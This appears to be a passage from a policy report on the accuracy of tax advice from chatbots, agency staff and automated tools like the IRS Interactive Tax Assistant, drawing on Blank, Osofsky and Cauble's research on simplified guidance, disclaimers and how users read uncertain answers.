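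NerdWallet describes its scoring scales but does not publish the average scores. As printed, the clarity scale gives the top mark to an unclear answer. The company also earns money from partners whose products it features, which could be a conflict of interest because one question asks for a product recommendation. None of the scales gives a chatbot credit for saying that the law is uncertain.

Other journalists have found a similar gap between simple and complicated questions. The New York Times' *A word to the wise* (2026) reports that chatbots answered simple tax questions and explained a complex form well, but that Claude made many errors when calculating refunds. In an earlier test described by the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), the Washington Post asked the chatbots of two leading tax preparation companies 16 complex questions. Up to half of their first responses were inaccurate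 or irrelevant.

### Comparing like with like

| Who answered | Sample | Correct | Who judged | Borderline questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA phone staff, general questions on individual tax | 50 calls | 17% | Auditors | Unknown, as the questions are unpublished |
| CRA phone staff, all subjects | Over 100,000 recordings a year | 92% | The CRA | Unknown |
| Charlie, scripted version | 6 questions | 2 of 6 | Auditors | Unknown, as the questions are unpublished |
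| Other public AI tools | The same 6 questions | 5 of 6 | Auditors | Unknown, as the questions are unpublished |
| Charlie, generative version | Tests before release | About 90% | The CRA | Unknown |
| IRS walk-in staff | 61 visits | 54% | TIGTA, using the IRS's tool | None |
| Three general chatbots, quiz questions | 27 transcripts | Nearly all | NerdWallet, using an IRS quiz | None apparent |

Chatbots may now give better tax advice than officials on short questions with settled answers, but this table cannot show that, because only Charlie and the other public tools answered the same questions. The agencies' own figures are also the hardest to check, since each agency chose the questions, marked the answers and published the result.

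The table shows that official staff are a weak standard of comparison. An assistant that refers someone to a tax help line may be sending her to a source that is less accurate and slow to reach. The Auditor General's office found that callers to the CRA who chose to speak to a person waited 31 minutes on average in 2024–25. For a borderline product, suggesting the written request for a ruling described earlier is better than giving a phone number.

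### Whether the answer signalled doubt

These tests all measure whether an answer was right, but not whether the user could tell when it was doubtful. Suppose two employees each take a call about the oat bar described earlier. One says it is standard-rated. The other says it is probably standard-rated, but that it could arguably be treated as a cake and the maker should ask for a written ruling. An auditor with "standard-rated" on the answer sheet would mark both accurate.

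An auditor could test whether an assistant's warnings are useful by mixing borderline questions with settled ones and recording how often it expresses doubt about each kind. For example, an assistant that expresses doubt on 8 of 10 borderline questions and 1 of 20 settled ones helps users see which answers need checking. If it expressed doubt on all 30, its warnings wouldn't help them do this. The Gov.uk chatbot comes close to this, because Which? found that every answer encourages the user to check the official guidance, so a seller of Jaffa Cakes and a seller of giant marshmallows would see the same advice.

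## Simplified official answers, warnings and how readers take them

Official guidance often leaves out exceptions and doubts to keep explanations short. Blank and Osofsky (2017) named this practice in *Simplexity*. Simplexity occurs when a government presents complex law as if it were simple, without changing the law. For example, HMRC would be doing this if it told shops only that "biscuits are zero-rated" while the special rule for chocolate-covered biscuits still applied.

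The US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky then studied the tools that agencies use to explain the law automatically. For *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), they examined the tools of every US federal agency between 2019 and 2023, interviewed officials who ran the tools, and compared the answers with the underlying law. They did not interview users, so their examples show how a tool could mislead someone but not how often it does.

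Blank and Osofsky's main tax example in *Automated Agencies* is the Interactive Tax Assistant, which the IRS launched in 2010 as a public version of software its phone staff already used. They report that it covered 55 topics in January 2021 and received more than five million visits in 2020, about twice as many as in a typical year. It does not use a language model. The user picks a topic and chooses from fixed answers to a series of questions. Each choice determines the next question, until the tool displays a conclusion. Zelenak, in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, points out that this is only a decision tree, a kind of flowchart that people have printed on paper since 1963.

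### The MBA example

The tax law professor Emily Cauble retells an example of Blank and Osofsky's in *Exceptional Cases*, an essay on their work (Cauble, 2025). A recent graduate has just started a job at a large company and wants to take an MBA. She would have to pay for it herself, and could perhaps afford it if the cost were tax-deductible.

One of the tool's questions is whether the costs relate to a business or "employment already established at the time the education was undertaken". The graduate has a job, so she answers yes. After some more questions, the tool's answer leads her to believe that she can deduct the costs. But according to a sentence lower down in the same answer, employees can no longer deduct educational expenses.

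The answer can be wrong for two reasons. Courts have given the everyday-sounding phrase "already established" a legal meaning, which someone who has only just started work may not meet. Even if her "yes" is correct, the sentence lower down overrides the conclusion because she is an employee. If the degree costs $80,000 and her marginal tax rate is 24%, she is counting on $19,200 that she will never receive, and she may not find out until she already has the degree.

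The tool can also lead people to pay too much tax. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a college swimmer uses it to find out whether her scholarship is taxable. One question is how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform. Her award letter requires her to stay fit enough to compete, so she chooses "All", and the tool's answer is that she should include the scholarship in her income. Blank and Osofsky think this answer may be incorrect.

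An accurate answer can also mislead if it covers too little. "Emma", the US immigration service's chatbot, tells permanent residents that trips abroad of less than a year usually don't affect their status. Someone planning to spend eight months abroad with a sick relative might stop reading there, without clicking through to the page which explains that an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen.

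### The case for simple answers

Blank and Osofsky accept that these tools have benefits. Officials told them that many people will not read complex legal requirements, and a 2010 law requires agencies to write clearly for the public. Automated tools are available at any hour and respond faster and more consistently than staff. The IRS built the original internal version because its phone staff, working from printed publications, had given callers conflicting answers. The public version does well on simple questions, such as when a tax return is due.

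The number of people seeking help is another argument for simplified answers. Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, reports that people had used the tool about 1.3 million times in 2023 by early May, and that IRS staff answered about nine million calls during that filing season. Giving all of these people individual legal advice would be unaffordable, and giving them the statute instead would not help much. Cauble cites a 1984 experiment in which accounting students answered more questions correctly, and faster, after reading a commercial explanation of a tax rule than after reading the rule itself.

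Lawrence Zelenak, another tax law professor, agrees with Blank and Osofsky that some simplexity is inevitable (Zelenak, 2017). He has since argued that if automated answers are highly reliable, it will rarely matter whether people have a legal right to rely on them. He expected US agencies to avoid generative chatbots because one absurd answer could publicly humiliate them. Canada's tax agency adopted one in November 2025.

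Zelenak's argument is persuasive for routine questions but much weaker for borderline ones, because a tool can be highly reliable overall and still fail most people with unusual facts. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS knowingly accepts such errors because it prefers answers that are correct for most people, even if they are incorrect for some. They give the example of a taxpayer who is refused a deduction for a home health aide by the tool, arguably wrongly.

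### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

At present the user bears most of the consequences when a simplified answer is misleading. The graduate cannot claim the deduction just because the IRS's own tool led her to expect it. If she claims it anyway and the IRS notices, she owes the tax and interest and may have to argue reasonable cause to avoid a penalty. The swimmer may never discover her mistake. If she discovers it after the deadline for amending her return, the tool's answer does not entitle her to an extension.

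Blank and Osofsky propose changing this. They distinguish "unilateral" guidance, which gives every user the same words, from "bilateral" guidance, which depends on what the user enters. They would let people hold an agency to unilateral guidance they had reasonably relied on. Reasonable reliance on either kind would be a defence against penalties. Under this scheme the graduate would still lose her deduction, because the tool's answer depended on her "yes", but she could avoid a penalty.

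Cauble doubts that the Interactive Tax Assistant is bilateral guidance. She calls its answers closer to unilateral guidance in disguise, because the IRS wrote every question and every possible reply and so could have foreseen each route to a wrong answer. The agency cannot predict what a chatbot built on a language model will write. Private rulings also differ from the tool, since the taxpayer must disclose all the relevant facts, whereas the tool's user can only answer the questions it contains.

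Cauble also worries that if the IRS were bound by its guidance, some people would pay less tax than the law requires and others would misread the guidance on purpose. For example, an aspiring model who buys artificial teeth to look better might sincerely believe the IRS's statement that artificial teeth are deductible, or she might suspect that it wasn't meant for her. Cauble finds no fully satisfying solution, but exempting taxpayers from penalties avoids the first problem because they still pay the tax.

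Blank and Osofsky first reported their findings to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warned that seemingly personalised answers may lead people to rely on them too much. The full recommendation, which ACUS adopted on 16 June 2022 and published in the Federal Register (2022), is milder than the proposals in Blank and Osofsky's later article. It recommends that agencies "consider whether, or under what circumstances" relying on a tool's answers in good faith should excuse a penalty, but not that those answers should ever bind the agency.

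When the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, agencies should be open about the limits of the advice. They should give users a dated written record of the conversation. An agency that reserves the right to depart from a tool's answer should say so prominently. The Interactive Tax Assistant now lets users print their questions and answers, which it previously did not.

### What readers conclude

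Cauble tested how people understand this guidance. In October 2023 she surveyed 2,404 US adults online and kept the responses of the 2,191 who had paid attention. Each read about one taxpayer and one form of IRS guidance, which was an extract from a publication, screenshots of the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented phone call with IRS staff. There were four taxpayers:

- A raffle winner has her prize, a refrigerator, sent to a friend. She owes tax on it, but the guidance mentions an exception for people who refuse a prize.
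- An aspiring model replaces her teeth to improve her appearance. She cannot deduct the cost, but the guidance lists artificial teeth as deductible.
- A woman whitens teeth that chemotherapy has discoloured. She may be able to deduct the cost, but the guidance rules out whitening.
- A woman with breathing difficulties leaves a smoky city on her doctor's advice and sees no doctor while away. She may be able to deduct the trip, but the guidance requires travel for medical services.

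The last two are borderline cases. In 1949 courts refused to let a heart patient's husband deduct her trips to milder climates, but in 1954 they allowed a couple to deduct trips to Florida because doctors had prescribed sunshine for their particular illnesses. In 2003 the IRS ruled that whitening teeth yellowed by age was not deductible, partly because no disfiguring disease or treatment had caused the discolouration, so the chemotherapy patient could argue that whitening is deductible.

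| Taxpayer | Mistaken or possibly mistaken conclusion | Publication readers who reached it | Tool users who reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle winner | Prize is not taxable | 43% of 183 | 29% of 190 |
| Aspiring model | Teeth are deductible | 47% of 188 | 91% of 176 |
| Chemotherapy patient | Whitening is not deductible | 78% of 178 | 95% of 178 |
| Woman avoiding smoke | Trip is not deductible | 77% of 176 | 53% of 174 |

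All four differences between the publication and the tool are statistically significant. The tool did better for the raffle winner because it put "taxable" first and the irrelevant exception further down. It did worse for the model because it left out the rule on cosmetic procedures, which decided her case. Many publication readers saw that rule but thought the separate section on artificial teeth overrode it. Short words and sentences did not prevent such mistakes. The extract about prizes scored at roughly a seventh-grade reading level, but 43% of its readers misunderstood it.

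Tool users were less likely to rule out the smoke trip, but some had misread a question. The publication states that a doctor's advice does not make a trip for general health deductible. The tool includes this point in a question, and some users apparently took it to mean a doctor's advice was required. One explained that the taxpayer qualified "because we are able to answer yes to the questions".

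The whitening result matters most for borderline cases. An unqualified official answer convinced almost everyone that an unsettled question was settled, much as ambiguity collapse does in a language model, and 70% of those tool users were very or extremely confident in their conclusion. Confidence did not indicate who was right. Across the 12 groups, 53% to 75% of people who were mistaken or possibly mistaken were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who were probably right.

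These figures also allow a rough test of the case for simplicity. Suppose the raffle winner stands for ordinary users, whom extra detail can only confuse, and the model for exceptional users, who need it. Let *e* be the share of users who are exceptional. The simple version misleads fewer people overall when

0.29(1 − *e*) + 0.91*e* < 0.43(1 − *e*) + 0.47*e*,

which means when *e* is below about 24%. Few topics probably have that many exceptional users, so an agency that counts only errors has good reason to simplify. But the exceptional users pay for it, with an error rate of 91% instead of 47%. This is only an illustration, because the two scenarios involve different rules.

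The respondents judged an invented person's taxes, and 54% had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of US adults. They also read short extracts Cauble had chosen, whereas the full publication on medical expenses has 27 pages. She had thought the tool might make people more confident than the publication did, and this may explain why it did not.

### What a general warning leaves out

Each answer from the Interactive Tax Assistant has a disclaimer that it "does not constitute written advice in response to a specific written request" under section 6404(f) of the tax code. Cauble calls this wording cryptic in *Disclaimers*. Section 6404(f) automatically cancels penalties for people who followed incorrect written advice that the IRS gave them at their request, so the disclaimer means the tool's users do not get that protection. The disclaimer does not mention the tax, the interest or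 the deadline for amending a return. The IRS publications in the survey have no disclaimer.

Cauble asked respondents what would happen if the taxpayer followed the guidance and it proved wrong. The first two taxpayers had paid too little tax, and the other two had paid too much.

| Expectation | Publication, no disclaimer | Tool, with disclaimer | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle winner will face no penalty | 43% | 36% | 43% |
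| Model will face no penalty | 48% | 49% | 45% |
| Chemotherapy patient will get extra time to amend | 49% | 56% | 62% |
| Woman avoiding smoke will get extra time to amend | 60% | 48% | 49% |

Tool users were less likely than publication readers to expect relief in two scenarios and slightly or somewhat more likely in the other two. The disclaimer therefore had no consistent effect, although Cauble did not test the same answer with and without it. One respondent asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?", but very few others mentioned the disclaimer.

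A clearer general warning, such as "this may not apply to you", would still not help people who do not know that their situation is an exception. The graduate has no reason to think that being an employee matters. Someone with a good adviser would find out, but people on low incomes depend more on official help. In a 2017 IRS survey, just under 60% of taxpayers with incomes below $20,000 said they were very likely to use the agency's phone line, compared with just over 40% of those with incomes above $50,000.

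Adding a warning to "consult a professional" may not help much, because a client could pay a tax preparer and receive the same simplified statement she had already read. Cauble asked 143 professional preparers which sources they would check before answering a client's question, and 59% mentioned the IRS's informal guidance or its website, though most said they normally use other sources too.

Cauble proposes that the tool ask more questions before giving an answer. For artificial teeth, it could ask whether the work was only to improve the user's appearance and, if so, whether it corrected damage from a disease or injury. The tool could then show the rule on cosmetic procedures only to the people it affects, so that it doesn't distract everyone else. The questions should be about plain facts, because "Were you employed by a company?" is easier to answer correctly than a question about an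 "established" trade.

This makes the tool slower, and the IRS already estimates that the medical expenses topic takes 15 minutes. It also works badly where a classification depends on all the circumstances, because nobody can list every relevant fact in advance. For those topics, Cauble suggests that the tool could direct users to the right part of a publication, provided the publication explains that the answer depends on the circumstances. An assistant built on a language model has the advantage that users can describe their situation in their own words, but it still has to recognise which facts matter.

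### One warning rewritten

The woman who fled the smoke would see a statement that her trip is not deductible, followed by the disclaimer about section 6404(f). A specific warning could replace that disclaimer:

> The IRS's guidance treats this trip as not deductible because you did not travel to get medical services. The law is less certain. Courts have allowed some trips that a doctor prescribed and refused others. Your case is stronger if the smoke was making a diagnosed illness worse and you came home when the air improved, and weaker if you have taken similar trips as holidays. A doctor's recommendation alone is not enough. If you claim the deduction and lose, you will owe the tax and interest, and perhaps a penalty. If you leave it out and later find that you could have claimed it, having followed this answer will not give you extra time to amend your return. You may want to save a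 copy of this page with your doctor's letter.

| Change | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| States that the law is uncertain | 95% of tool users took a flat "no" on whitening as the answer, although the law is unsettled |
| Names the facts that help or hurt her case | 91% of tool users misjudged the model's teeth when the tool left out the deciding rule, compared with 47% of publication readers |
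| States the point about doctors directly | Some tool users misread the same point when it was part of a question |
| Explains penalties and the deadline | Between 36% and 56% of tool users expected relief, despite the disclaimer |

The new warning is about five times as long as the old one, and people may skip it. The raffle result is a reason to keep it short, because a detail that doesn't apply can mislead. The assistant could drop the sentence about holidays, for example, if it had already asked about earlier trips.

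Cauble did not test a warning like this, and her respondents read official guidance instead of a language model's answers. Her survey therefore cannot show whether people would act differently on "not deductible", "probably not deductible" and "about a 40% chance". It also does not isolate the effect of length, since her longer texts contained different information. The survey did not compare AI advice with a lawyer's. The nearest comparison is between the tool and the phone call, and respondents expected broadly similar protection from both.

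A researcher could test the wording by randomly assigning people to read the same answer with no hedge, a verbal hedge, a percentage or the specific warning. Another group could read a longer version that adds no information. Each group should also see a settled case, to check whether the warning creates needless doubt. Detecting a fall in mistaken conclusions from 50% to 40% would require about 390 people per group. Cauble's study, with roughly 180 per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.
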